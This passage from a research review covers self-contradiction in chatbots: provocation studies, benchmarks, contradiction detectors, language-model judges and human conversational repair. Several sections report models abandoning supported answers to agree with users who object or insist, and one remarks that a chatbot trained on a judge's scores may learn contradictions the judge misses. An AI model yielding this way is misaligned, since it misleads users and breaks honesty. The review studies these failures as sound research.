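Zheng and colleagues provoked contradictions by changing what the user said next. They began with a question to the bot or, for follow-up questions about the user, with something the user said about themselves. They recorded the bot's reply and then generated a second user utterance in one of eight ways. The table shows how often the bot's next reply contradicted the history or confused the two speakers' roles:

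| User's second utterance | History contradiction, EVA / PLATO | Role confusion, EVA / PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| A short, uninformative reply | 4% / 3% | 14% / 27% |
| A question about something the bot said | 31% / 17% | 2% / 10% |
| A question about something the user said | 31% / 22% | 6% / 12% |
| The same, usually beginning "Do you know" | 62% / 43% | 0% / 3% |
| The first question in other words | 24% / 21% | 1% / 7% |
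| The first question with a synonym | 25% / 18% | 0% / 5% |
| The first question with an antonym | 32% / 16% | 1% / 3% |
| The first question with a negation | 28% / 15% | 1% / 4% |

The short replies are the best evidence that bots confuse who said what. If the user only hesitates, the last substantial utterance is often the bot's own question, and the bot may answer it. PLATO confused the roles in 27 percent of these cases and in no more than 12 percent of cases of any other kind.

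"Do you know" questions produced the most history contradictions, but some of these, like the reply about chrysanthemums, are debatable. People usually ask such questions when the other person may not know, so "I don't know" is probably a common answer in the training data.

The repeated questions are a clearer case. EVA and PLATO gave incompatible answers about a fifth to a quarter of the time when asked the same question twice in slightly different words. Only one utterance separated the two answers, and nothing about the models' supposed lives had changed. This is what we would expect if a model picks a plausible answer each time and its previous answer has only limited influence.

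Like Sato and colleagues' collection, these percentages come from deliberate attempts to provoke contradictions. Zheng and colleagues compare the questions with altered words to a user trying to trick the bot. Both chatbots are also outdated.

### Whether the model had a consistent reply available

When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may have failed to generate any consistent reply, or it may have generated one but ranked it too low. *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* separates these possibilities by examining all the candidate replies a model generates (its n-best list), not just the one it outputs.

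The researchers used questions that almost force a yes or no answer. For example, after the model says "Yeah I'm in North Carolina," the user asks either "Are you in North Carolina?", which calls for a yes, or "Aren't you in South Carolina?", which calls for a no. A separate program classified each candidate reply as a yes or a no, so its mistakes also affect the results.

The study defines two measures. Certainty is the share of questions for which the list contains at least one consistent candidate. Variety is the average share of consistent candidates in those lists:

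Certainty = |Q′| / |Q|

Variety = (1 / |Q′|) × Σ cnt(f(q)) / |f(q)|

Q is the set of questions, and Q′ contains the questions with at least one consistent candidate. For a question q in Q′, f(q) is the list of candidates and cnt(f(q)) is the number that are consistent. Suppose a model produces ten candidates for each of four questions, and 10, 6, 2 and 0 of them, respectively, are consistent. Certainty is 3/4, or 0.75, and Variety is (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.6.

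With ordinary beam search and ten candidates, the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot had a Certainty of 0.856 on questions that called for a yes and 0.768 on those that called for a no. For nearly a quarter of the "no" questions, all ten candidates were contradictory, so even a perfect filter could not have found a good reply. A version about a seventh of the size did only slightly worse, at 0.806 and 0.747.

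Generating more candidates helps. With 40, a small model called DialoGPT always produced at least one consistent reply. But for questions that called for a no, only 58 percent of its candidates were consistent, compared with about 50 percent for choosing at random between yes and no. A developer would still have to rely heavily on the filter and might have to discard the most interesting replies.

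The researchers also compared different ways of training and sampling from BlenderBot. Standard training only raises the probability of the replies people gave. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of contradictory ones, by an amount that depends on a weight, α. In the table, the first number in each pair is for questions that call for a yes and the second for those that call for a no:

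| Method | Certainty | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, original model | 0.856 / 0.768 | 0.824 / 0.737 |
| Random sampling from likely words | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.755 / 0.462 |
| Further standard training (α = 0) | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.406 / 0.759 |
| Unlikelihood training (α = 1) | 0.943 / 0.900 | 0.920 / 0.938 |
| Unlikelihood training (α = 10) | 0.910 / 0.937 | 0.969 / 0.968 |

The last three rows come closest to directly testing whether training causes contradictions, because the models differ only in α. The penalty raised the share of consistent candidates from 41 to at least 92 percent for one kind of question and from 76 to at least 94 percent for the other. Learning to predict likely replies was therefore not enough to make the model consistent, and a different training goal helped a lot. But the experiment doesn't show that having many different speakers in the training data caused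 the problem, since the researchers did not vary the speakers.

### Current language models

Some errors that were common in these older systems now seem to be rare. In Sato and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT already avoided contradictions within a single reply, and it seldom contradicted a recent statement even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Newer models are also much better at using what the user has told them, but they still often abandon their earlier answers when the user suggests something else.

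*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models in conversations of up to ten turns. One category, self-coherence, checks whether a model stays consistent with its earlier replies. In one test, the model has given instructions for setting up an e-reader, in which the step after connecting to Wi-Fi is registering the device. The user later says the e-reader is connected and asks whether all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models agreed, which is a contradiction error because it contradicts their own instructions without withdrawing them.

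Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model for self-coherence in the original study, passed 45 percent of these tests, and GPT-4o passed 14 percent. These scores understate ordinary performance because the researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed.

In March 2026, self-coherence was still "stubbornly difficult" according to *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026), although every model in the top ten scored above 38.5 percent on it. Models had improved more at remembering information about the user, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy when suggesting desserts. The best score in that category was about 42 percent in the original study and 82 percent in the update, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the benchmark's maintainers had revised 54 tests and replaced the model that judged the answers.

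Overall scores have continued to rise. The best on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard was 75.5 percent in April 2026, and by October Scale Labs listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 82 percent. These figures average all four categories, so self-coherence may have improved more or less than the overall score.

Developers often give a chatbot its persona as an instruction at the start of a conversation. The MultiChallenge category closest to this is instruction retention, which tests whether a model keeps following such an instruction, and Gupta and Siegel report real gains there too. But the instructions in the benchmark are requests such as recommending only films suitable for children. Keeping an invented childhood, job and family consistent over weeks of chat is harder, and good scores on this benchmark don't show that a model can do it.

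### Long conversations

The effect of conversation length is less clear. *MultiChallenge* found no visible relationship between the number of turns and models' scores. By contrast, research reviewed in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that models become less consistent over several turns, partly because they settle on an answer too early and then rely on it. One of the studies it cites also attributed the decline to errors carried forward from earlier turns and the need for information from far back in the conversation.

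The findings may be compatible. The conversations in MultiChallenge average only about 1,200 words, a small fraction of what the models can process. Its selection process could also hide an effect of length. If short conversations are usually easier, few of them would cause three of six models to fail, and those that did would be unusually difficult for some other reason.

A model can also contradict an earlier answer that is still in its input. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how strongly an earlier answer influences a model to repeat it. They asked models to judge whether everyday behavior in short stories was wrong or acceptable, and repeated each question 21 times to see how often a model gave each verdict. If the verdicts varied, they put the less common one into the transcript as the model's own earlier answer and asked again.

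A model that ignored the transcript would return to its usual verdict at its usual rate. Nine current models did so at only 53 percent of that rate when the transcript contained a bare verdict, and at 37 to 40 percent when it also contained reasons. An earlier answer in the transcript therefore makes a change of answer less likely, especially if the model gave reasons, but doesn't prevent one.

### Reversals when a user objects

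*Not One Belief* (2026) notes earlier research showing that merely asking "Are you sure?" makes models change their answers and become less accurate. To see how current models respond to objections, Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation twice. In one version, the user objected to the model's verdict in a single line before asking for the verdict again, and in the other, that line was deleted. They measured the objection's effect as the difference between the two reversal rates, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway.

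The eleven models reacted in very different ways. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a user who states the opposite opinion fairly confidently and of one who mildly questions the answer without offering another:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
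| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either. A single "reversal rate" would be misleading, because a model that resists doubt may yield to an opinion, or vice versa. Most of the models ran without visible reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason before answering.

Models reversed themselves about 40 percentage points more often on questions where their verdicts had varied than on those where all 21 had agreed. They sometimes reversed unanimous verdicts too. Claude Sonnet 5 had always judged it acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, but called it wrong after the user disagreed.

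These stories have no official right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems. When a user challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6, it usually worked through the problem again and reached the correct answer. It changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku changed right answers more often than wrong ones.

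Longer conversations give users more chances to insist on an answer. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A typical user might suspect that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The tested model should say that nothing proves this, and keep saying so if the user only replies, "I need you to take my side."

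On average, the eight models gave up a supported position under pressure in 33 percent of the 390 conversations. The rate ranged from 14 percent for the firmest model to 46 percent for the least firm. Another language model scored the conversations, and its ratings matched people's ratings about as closely as people's matched each other's. Most failures of any kind came after the first reply, which suggests that persistence matters.

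The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke these failures. They made two versions of each and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight tested models, had failed. Neither they nor Huang and Zhang report how many of the models explicitly changed their position. Those that did had withdrawn the earlier claim, which is a different mistake from a contradiction error.

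When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritize accuracy, the share of conversations in which a model gave up a supported position fell from 33 to 5 percent, though most models also became colder towards the user. The models and scenarios were the same in both conditions, and the earlier answers were just as available. Most of these reversals therefore seem to come from a tendency to agree with the user rather than from the model losing track of what it had said.

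## Detecting contradictory replies

People can't read every reply a chatbot produces, so a developer who wants to prevent contradictions needs a program that recognizes them. The definition of a contradiction error depends on what an ordinary reader would consider reasonable, which can't be written as a simple rule, so researchers have tried to train programs on examples instead. The results also show how consistently people apply the definition, since a program can't learn a distinction that people draw differently each time.

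### Building DECODE

Nie and colleagues built the best-known set of examples, DECODE ("dialogue contradiction detection"). They showed crowd workers part of a conversation from one of four existing collections and asked them to continue it so that the last utterance contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers also marked the earlier utterances that it contradicted. Each worker first had to judge five test dialogues correctly and could contribute at most 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's writing habits.

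The workers wrote 17,713 dialogues in which they contradicted themselves on purpose. Three other people checked about 6,300 of these. All three saw a contradiction in only 4,121, or 65 percent, and none of them saw one in 8 percent.

Nie and colleagues set aside the 4,121 unanimous cases for development and testing and used the other 13,592 for training. They added an equal number of consistent dialogues from the same four collections, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent.

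A second test used real chatbot mistakes. Workers talked to a range of chatbots and marked replies in which the bot contradicted itself. The researchers told some of the workers to provoke contradictions. The test has 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction.

### Two detectors

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, to detect contradictions. In both, they trained it further to estimate the probability f that a reply contradicts an earlier text.

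The whole-context detector joins all the earlier utterances into one text, with markers showing who is speaking, and compares the reply with all of it at once:

ŷ = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The utterance-based detector takes the set S of earlier utterances by the same speaker, pairs each with the reply, and keeps the highest score:

ŷ = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ ∈ S }

Each detector reports a contradiction if its ŷ is above 0.5. In the conversation with the stay-at-home mom, suppose the bot's two earlier utterances score 0.02 and 0.93 when paired with its reply about having no kids. The maximum is 0.93, so the utterance-based detector reports a contradiction, and the higher-scoring pair shows where it is. But this detector doesn't use the user's words, so it misses partner contradictions.

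Taking the maximum can also cause problems in long conversations, because every extra pair is another chance of a false alarm. If each consistent pair had a 1 percent chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a consistent reply would trigger a false alarm about 5 percent of the time after five earlier utterances. After 50, the figure would be about 39 percent:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The table shows the accuracy of both detectors, along with two utterance-based ones that learned from other data:

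| Detector | Training data | DECODE test | Dialogues with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-context | DECODE | 96.85% | 70.03% |
| Utterance-based | DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |
| Utterance-based | Sentence pairs from captions and other texts | 77.40% | 73.17% |
| Utterance-based | Sentence pairs based on chatbot personas | 76.54% | 75.26% |

DECODE was clearly better training data than pairs of isolated sentences. The detector given the whole conversation did best on the DECODE test, but its accuracy fell by nearly 27 points on conversations with real chatbots.

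A test in which Nie and colleagues deleted the contradicted turns helps explain why. The whole-context detector was right in only 34.4 percent of these cases and still reported a contradiction in the rest. It had evidently learned to rely on cues in the wording. The last line of every contradictory dialogue had been written specifically to contradict, whereas the consistent dialogues ended with ordinary conversation. A line like "Ash stains on your pants is not a big deal though" may look like a contradiction whatever came before it.

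The utterance-based detector was right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Comparing utterances in pairs seems to have made it rely more on the contradiction itself, though it still raised a false alarm in about one in five.

### When contradictions are rare

Half of the test dialogues contain a contradiction, but contradictions are much less common in ordinary conversation. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran their detectors on every chatbot reply in the 764 dialogues, not just the last one in each. Of the 8,933 utterances, 381 (4.3 percent) were contradictions.

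The best detector had a recall of 74.28 percent, meaning that it flagged that share of the real contradictions. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was only 23.94 percent:

- Contradictions caught: 0.7428 × 381 ≈ 283
- Replies flagged: 283 / 0.2394 ≈ 1,182
- False alarms: 1,182 − 283 ≈ 900

The detector was right about 89 percent of the time. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 95.7 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure when contradictions are rare.

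The detector wrongly flagged only about 10.5 percent of consistent replies, but there were 22 times as many of those as contradictions. If p is the share of replies that are contradictory, then:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be 88 percent if half of all replies were contradictory, but about 7 percent if only one in 100 were. Any single alarm therefore becomes less trustworthy as a chatbot contradicts itself less often.

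How much false alarms matter depends on what the detector is used for. If a chatbot apologized every time the detector flagged a contradiction, three out of four apologies would be unnecessary. False alarms do less harm when a developer only wants to compare the consistency of several chatbots, because they affect all the chatbots' scores. Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the detector's average score for a chatbot and how often people thought it contradicted itself.

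### Choosing among candidate replies

False alarms are also less costly when a detector chooses among candidate replies, since rejecting a consistent candidate only means using another one. Nie and colleagues tried this with a version of BlenderBot, using the detector to reorder its candidates. Half of the test contexts were ones in which a chatbot had contradicted itself, so the contradiction rates are higher than in normal use:

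| Method | Contradictions according to people | Contradictions according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Beam search with re-ranking | 32.0% | 22.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 31.8% | 29.0% |
| Top-k sampling with re-ranking | 25.6% | 1.1% |

Human judges found that re-ranking reduced contradictions by about six percentage points with both beam search and top-k sampling. Beam search often produced candidates that were slight rewordings of each other, so if the first was contradictory, the rest usually were too. Top-k sampling, which draws each word at random from the k most likely ones (here 40), gave more varied candidates, and at least one nearly always passed the detector.

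The detector's figure of 1.1 percent is misleading because the same program chose the replies and then scored them. If it missed a contradiction in a candidate reply, it could choose that reply and then count it as consistent. The figure therefore measures only how often the detector rejected every candidate. Nie and colleagues warned that the number was too optimistic.

The detector also missed more contradictions here than its earlier recall would suggest. Suppose that 31.8 percent of the sampled candidates were contradictory, and that it caught 74 percent of those while wrongly rejecting 10.5 percent of the consistent ones. A reply chosen at random from those it accepted would then be contradictory about 12 percent of the time:

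(0.318 × 0.26) / (0.318 × 0.26 + 0.682 × 0.895) ≈ 0.12

People found more than twice as many contradictions as the detector did, possibly because nearly all the candidate replies in some conversations were contradictory, so missing just one could let a contradiction through. The detector may also be worse at recognizing contradictions generated by chatbots than those written by people.

Sato and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They trained one detector on human-written replies from DECODE and another on the same number of chatbot replies from their own collection. The first was 95.2 percent accurate on human-written replies, but only 54 to 65.5 percent on replies from the eight chatbots in the collection. The second was 69 to 80 percent accurate on the chatbot replies, although its training data never included replies from the chatbot being tested.

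The collection may have favored the second detector, because all the replies in it answer follow-up questions from the same set of conversations. On Nie and colleagues' dialogues with chatbots, the gap was much smaller, at 78.7 versus 74.9 percent. Training on chatbots' mistakes helps, but the size of the improvement depends on the test.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge replies without special training. A developer gives it the conversation, a definition of the error and a question to answer. Petrak and colleagues note that language models generally need a description of an error to detect it reliably.

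The first results were poor. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 1,634 chatbot replies from the ABC-Eval conversations. Two people had independently labelled each reply. The table shows F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100:

| Judge | Self-contradiction | Partner contradiction |
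|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Detector trained on DECODE | 31.1 | Not tested |
| One person compared with the other | 44.3 | 48.8 |

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were basic. In one conversation, a bot said it hadn't heard of a singer, then called her latest album amazing as soon as the user named it. ChatGPT reported no contradiction, explaining that the bot was expressing a positive opinion. In another, ChatGPT attributed the user's words to the bot and reported a contradiction that wasn't there. The same confusion over who said what leads chatbots to contradict themselves.

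But even the two people agreed surprisingly little on which replies were self-contradictions. Only one of them saw a self-contradiction in 6.9 percent of replies, or about 113. Together with their F1 score, this implies that both saw one in only about 45. The definition seems precise enough for a machine to apply to clear cases, but many cases in ordinary chat aren't clear, and no detector can match both people's labels where they differ.

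Newer models are much better at the clear cases. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, tested several on 500 dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection, half of them contradictory:

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 89.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 86.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 51.9% | 94.4% |

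GPT-5 did better than the detectors that Sato and colleagues trained specifically for such replies, though the test samples differed. Llama's high recall means little, because the model labeled almost everything a contradiction.

False alarms remain a problem even for GPT-5, which wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the consistent replies. If only 4.3 percent of replies were contradictory, as in Nie and colleagues' conversations, only about 33 percent of the replies it flagged would be actual contradictions. The collection also leaves out replies that exactly one of three people found contradictory, which are probably among the hardest to judge. Newer models may well do better.

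### How much of the conversation a judge needs

Lewis and colleagues also tested a method that splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against a list of earlier ones. The list resembles the commitment stores that philosophers use, but it also includes facts from any available reference documents. GPT-5 detected 15.2 percent of contradictions when it checked claims without the full conversation, and 86.4 percent when the conversation was included.

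In one example, a speaker's brother lives out of town according to one claim and in the city according to another. Taken alone, the claims could be about different brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

The list was still useful to weaker models. When the researchers removed it but kept the conversation, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 66.4 percent, while GPT-5's fell by only one point. A list of commitments may help most when a model has trouble finding the relevant earlier statement.

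Context matters in task-oriented dialogue too. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) describes a method that treats a conversation as a set of constraints, such as that a booking must match the restaurant's details. The method was 91.6 percent accurate when it applied the constraints across the whole conversation, but 79 percent when it applied them locally.

These results seem to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that a detector did better when it compared utterances in pairs. Their whole-context detector probably did worse because it learned shortcuts from its training examples. A large language model doesn't need those examples, so it can benefit from the context without learning the same shortcuts.

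Language models are still sensitive to wording. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to DECODE dialogues and had people decide whether the correct answer had changed. They counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Adding a negation caused such a switch in 25 percent of cases for GPT-5 and 31 percent for GPT-4o, while spelling changes did so in only 1 percent of cases for GPT-5.

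Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that the models tend to rely on matching words rather than on logic. That is plausible, but negation can also make a dialogue harder to judge. Each test had only about 100 dialogues, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

Developers can also use a judge to train a chatbot. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to score whether an utterance is consistent with a persona or an earlier utterance, instead of the specially trained classifiers used in earlier work. A chatbot trained on one judge's scores may learn to produce contradictions that the judge misses, so people or a different judge should measure the improvement.

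### Explaining the contradiction

A judge that gives reasons is easier to check, but a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with fairly small language models (7 to 13 billion parameters). They counted an explanation as satisfactory if it was similar enough to a reference explanation written by ChatGPT.

Without further training, the models gave satisfactory explanations in only about 11 to 43 percent of cases. They also ranked differently on explanation than on detection. Mistral-7B detected contradictions with 63.8 percent accuracy but had the lowest share of satisfactory explanations, while LLaMA2-13B had the highest share but only 50.6 percent accuracy.

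After training, the models detected contradictions with 95 to 97 percent accuracy and gave satisfactory explanations in about 80 to 87 percent of cases. The detection scores may be inflated because ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two existing collections. A model could have done well partly by recognizing ChatGPT's style.

Some contradictions appear only when a judge combines several statements. If one town is north of a second, the second is north of a third, and the third is north of the first, no two of these claims conflict, but they cannot all be true. A detector that compares only pairs would miss this. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory descriptions of a fictional map. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15 percent of cases, and o4-mini, which reasons before answering, in 99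 percent.

Reasoning may help less with everyday contradictions, which often depend on what words mean in context. In Otmakhova and colleagues' tests on DECODE, the reasoning models were on average no more stable than the others.

A judge also has to recognize when two statements only seem to conflict, or it could wrongly flag ambiguous replies, such as the one about the promising interview. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested how well 13 models could explain how apparently contradictory statements could both be true. It found important limitations, and longer reasoning tended to go with less successful explanations.

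## How people notice and repair contradictions

Noticing a contradiction is harder for a person listening to a friend than for a program checking a transcript, because the listener can't reread what was said, soon has to reply, and hasn't been told to look for contradictions. Yet most people can remember a friend contradicting themselves without the conversation breaking down. Research on how people keep a conversation going helps to explain this, though little of it is about contradictions.

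### Grounding

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that contributing to a conversation takes more than saying the right sentence at the right time. The speaker and listener also try to establish a shared belief that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". This process is called grounding because it adds what was said to their common ground, the things they both take for granted.

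In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divide each contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. In one recorded conversation, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car. She said, "have a car?", he said "yeah", and she then answered no. Her answer completed the acceptance phase because it showed that she had understood the question.

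People try to make sure they understand each other with as little joint effort as possible, and how much evidence of understanding they want depends on what they are doing. Someone taking down a phone number often repeats it back, but someone hearing gossip may only nod.

Grounding concerns whether the listener has understood an utterance, not whether it is true or consistent with what came before. If a speaker says "I never drink coffee" and praises an espresso ten minutes later, the listener can understand both remarks and nod at each. But a listener who notices the clash may wonder whether they misheard or misunderstood one of them. A contradiction can therefore look like a problem of understanding, which people have well-practiced ways of handling.

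### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Repair is the set of moves by which speakers fix a problem of hearing, understanding or consistency. The classic account is by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, who studied recordings of everyday talk. They call the utterance that needs fixing the trouble source, and they distinguish who starts a repair from who completes it. Their recordings include all four combinations:

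| Started by | Completed by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A speaker says that his group is working on "a different thing", then changes this to "the same thing" |
| Listener | Speaker | A speaker says that Al is here today, a listener asks, "He is?", and the speaker answers, "Well he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker can't think of a man's first name, and the listener supplies it |
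| Listener | Listener | A speaker says that some people were "playing around", and the listener changes this to "fooling around" |

The first two examples are close to contradictions. In the first, "a different thing" and "the same thing" are incompatible, but the speaker replaces one with the other so quickly that nobody has to ask about it. In the second, the speaker withdraws the claim that Al is still here by saying "Well he was."

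Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a feature of how conversation is organized rather than anyone's wish. The speaker gets the first chances to fix a problem, during the utterance and just after it. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair and often wait slightly longer than usual before starting one. In one exchange, two seconds of silence passed before the listener asked, "He is?"

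When listeners do step in, they usually point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they know the answer. In one conversation, a speaker said it was about three o'clock. The listener asked what time it was, heard "Three, isn't it?" and said only, "I thought it was earlier." The speaker then gave the right time: "Oh, two. Sorry."

One reason listeners hold back from correcting a speaker is that if they understand an utterance well enough to correct it, they can usually just reply. Correcting it instead can come across as disagreement. Schegloff and colleagues found many errors that nobody corrected. They suggest that talk between parents and children may be an exception, since the children are still learning to monitor themselves.

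Nearly all repairs begin within three turns: the one containing the problem, the listener's next turn and the speaker's turn after that. A contradiction complicates this because it involves two utterances, and the first may have come many turns earlier. The second gives the listener a new chance to ask about both. If they don't ask then, they will probably have to return to a subject the conversation has left.

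A seeming contradiction can be the first sign that the listener misunderstood an earlier remark, and the speaker may not have contradicted themselves. *CoPrUS* (Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig, 2024) distinguishes non-understanding, which a listener notices immediately, from misunderstanding, which they notice only later, when something doesn't fit.

Repairs are common and usually brief. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 repairs started by listeners, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, the listener's question and the speaker's answer together were no longer than the utterance they fixed. Most of these repairs presumably didn't involve contradictions, but they show that people are used to stopping briefly to sort something out.

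### A contradiction turn by turn

Suppose Ben tells Ana over lunch that he never drinks coffee. Ten minutes later, while describing his vacation, he says a café near his hotel served the best espresso he has ever had.

Ben has the first chance to repair this. If he added that he drinks coffee only on vacation, Ana would have nothing to ask. He doesn't, so after a short pause she says, "I thought you didn't drink coffee?" She points out the conflict without correcting him. "I thought" allows that she may have misheard, and the question leaves the explanation to Ben. Ana also hasn't yet accepted his remark about the espresso, so the acceptance phase is still open.

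Ben answers, "Oh, I meant at home. It keeps me awake before work." He completes the repair by narrowing his claim that he never drinks coffee to cover only home, and his reason makes the narrower claim easier to believe. Ana says, "Fair enough. Was it expensive?" She accepts his explanation and returns to the subject of the café. The repair took two turns, her earlier question and his answer.

If Ben had denied ever saying that he didn't drink coffee, he and Ana might have started arguing about what he said at lunch, with no record to settle it. Ana's "But you said you never drink coffee" could also sound like an accusation. Schegloff and colleagues observe that people often hear a listener's attempt to start a repair as a sign that disagreement is coming.

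### How often people miss incoherence

Ana could only ask because she noticed the conflict. People seem to overestimate how reliably they would notice such problems. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), 20 students and professors considered a scenario in which someone suddenly starts talking as if to a different person. All 20 thought the conversation partner would notice and the change would disrupt the conversation.

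The researchers then created this situation by having pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to members of another pair, who were discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that this had happened to some people, asked whether it had happened to them, and paid $3 for a correct answer. In one experiment, the pairs looked for color differences between their copies of the cartoon. In the other, they discussed which of the people they would most and least like to spend a day with.

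Crossing conversations at random gave the researchers little control over how odd the stray messages were. In *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) therefore replaced one message to each participant with one of their own. In the first experiment, it implied that the picture on the screen included someone who wasn't there, such as Oprah. In the second, it implied the wrong gender for the apparent sender, whom the participant had sat opposite before the chat began. For example, a man might appear to call Marilyn Monroe an icon "for women like me".

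In a further experiment, 30 students each talked face to face with a partner who was secretly working with the researchers, discussing questions such as whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016, *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech*). The partner waited until the student was silent and said clearly, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous as an example of grammatical nonsense. A minute later, an experimenter stopped the conversation and asked what the student had noticed. Roberts, Galantucci and Langstein (2018) later named this blindness to incoherence in *Content deafness*.

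The table shows how many participants noticed, leaving out those whose answers were unreliable:

| Conversation | What didn't fit | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about color differences | Messages from another conversation | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Chat about famous people | Messages from another conversation | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Chat about famous people | A person missing from the picture | 20 of 35 (57%) |
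| Chat about famous people | The sender's gender | 22 of 33 (67%) |
| Face-to-face talk | A nonsense sentence | 10 of 30 (33%) |

Even these figures may be too high, because some participants probably guessed. When Galantucci and Roberts repeated their experiments with 20 people and no crossings, six of them (30 percent) still said that their conversation had been crossed. In the real experiments, 26 of all 40 participants (65 percent) said so, including those the researchers later left out. If people who noticed nothing guessed "crossed" 30 percent of the time, about half of the participants really noticed:

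(0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

This is a rough estimate, since a group of 20 is too small to measure guessing precisely.

The problems were easy to find when people looked for them. Four outside judges read the transcripts knowing that some conversations had been crossed, and they missed only one of the 20 crossed transcripts in the first experiment and four of the 20 in the second. Annotators who check chats for contradictions are also looking for problems, so they probably notice more than the people who were chatting.

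### Whether the same applies to contradictions

None of these experiments tested an ordinary self-contradiction, in which a speaker says one thing and later something incompatible. The gender experiment comes closest because the sender seems to make a false claim about themselves. But the claim conflicts with what the reader saw before the chat, not with anything the sender said earlier, and the reader can easily excuse it as a typing mistake. The nonsense sentence is even less like a self-contradiction because it makes no claim that could conflict with anything.

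Self-contradictions could be harder to notice than the problems in these experiments. Each statement makes sense on its own, so the listener has to remember the first one to notice the conflict. Roberts and colleagues mention the "Moses illusion", in which people overlook an error that is close in meaning to what they expect. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Listeners might overlook a contradiction for the same reason when a speaker mentions a sister in Leeds and later a sister in York.

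A contradiction about someone's job or family may matter more to a listener than a stray remark about Oprah. One participant became suspicious because his partner mentioned watching *Inglourious Basterds*, which didn't fit his idea of that person, rather than because of the planted message. Participants also detected the wrong gender somewhat more often than the missing celebrity, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

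The experiments can't fully separate missing a problem from quickly forgetting it. Of the ten students who said they had heard a nonsense sentence, only one could pick it out of a list a few minutes later. The samples are also small, and the same few researchers ran all the studies. This work is good evidence that people can overlook obvious incoherence, but the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to contradictions.

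### Noticing and saying nothing

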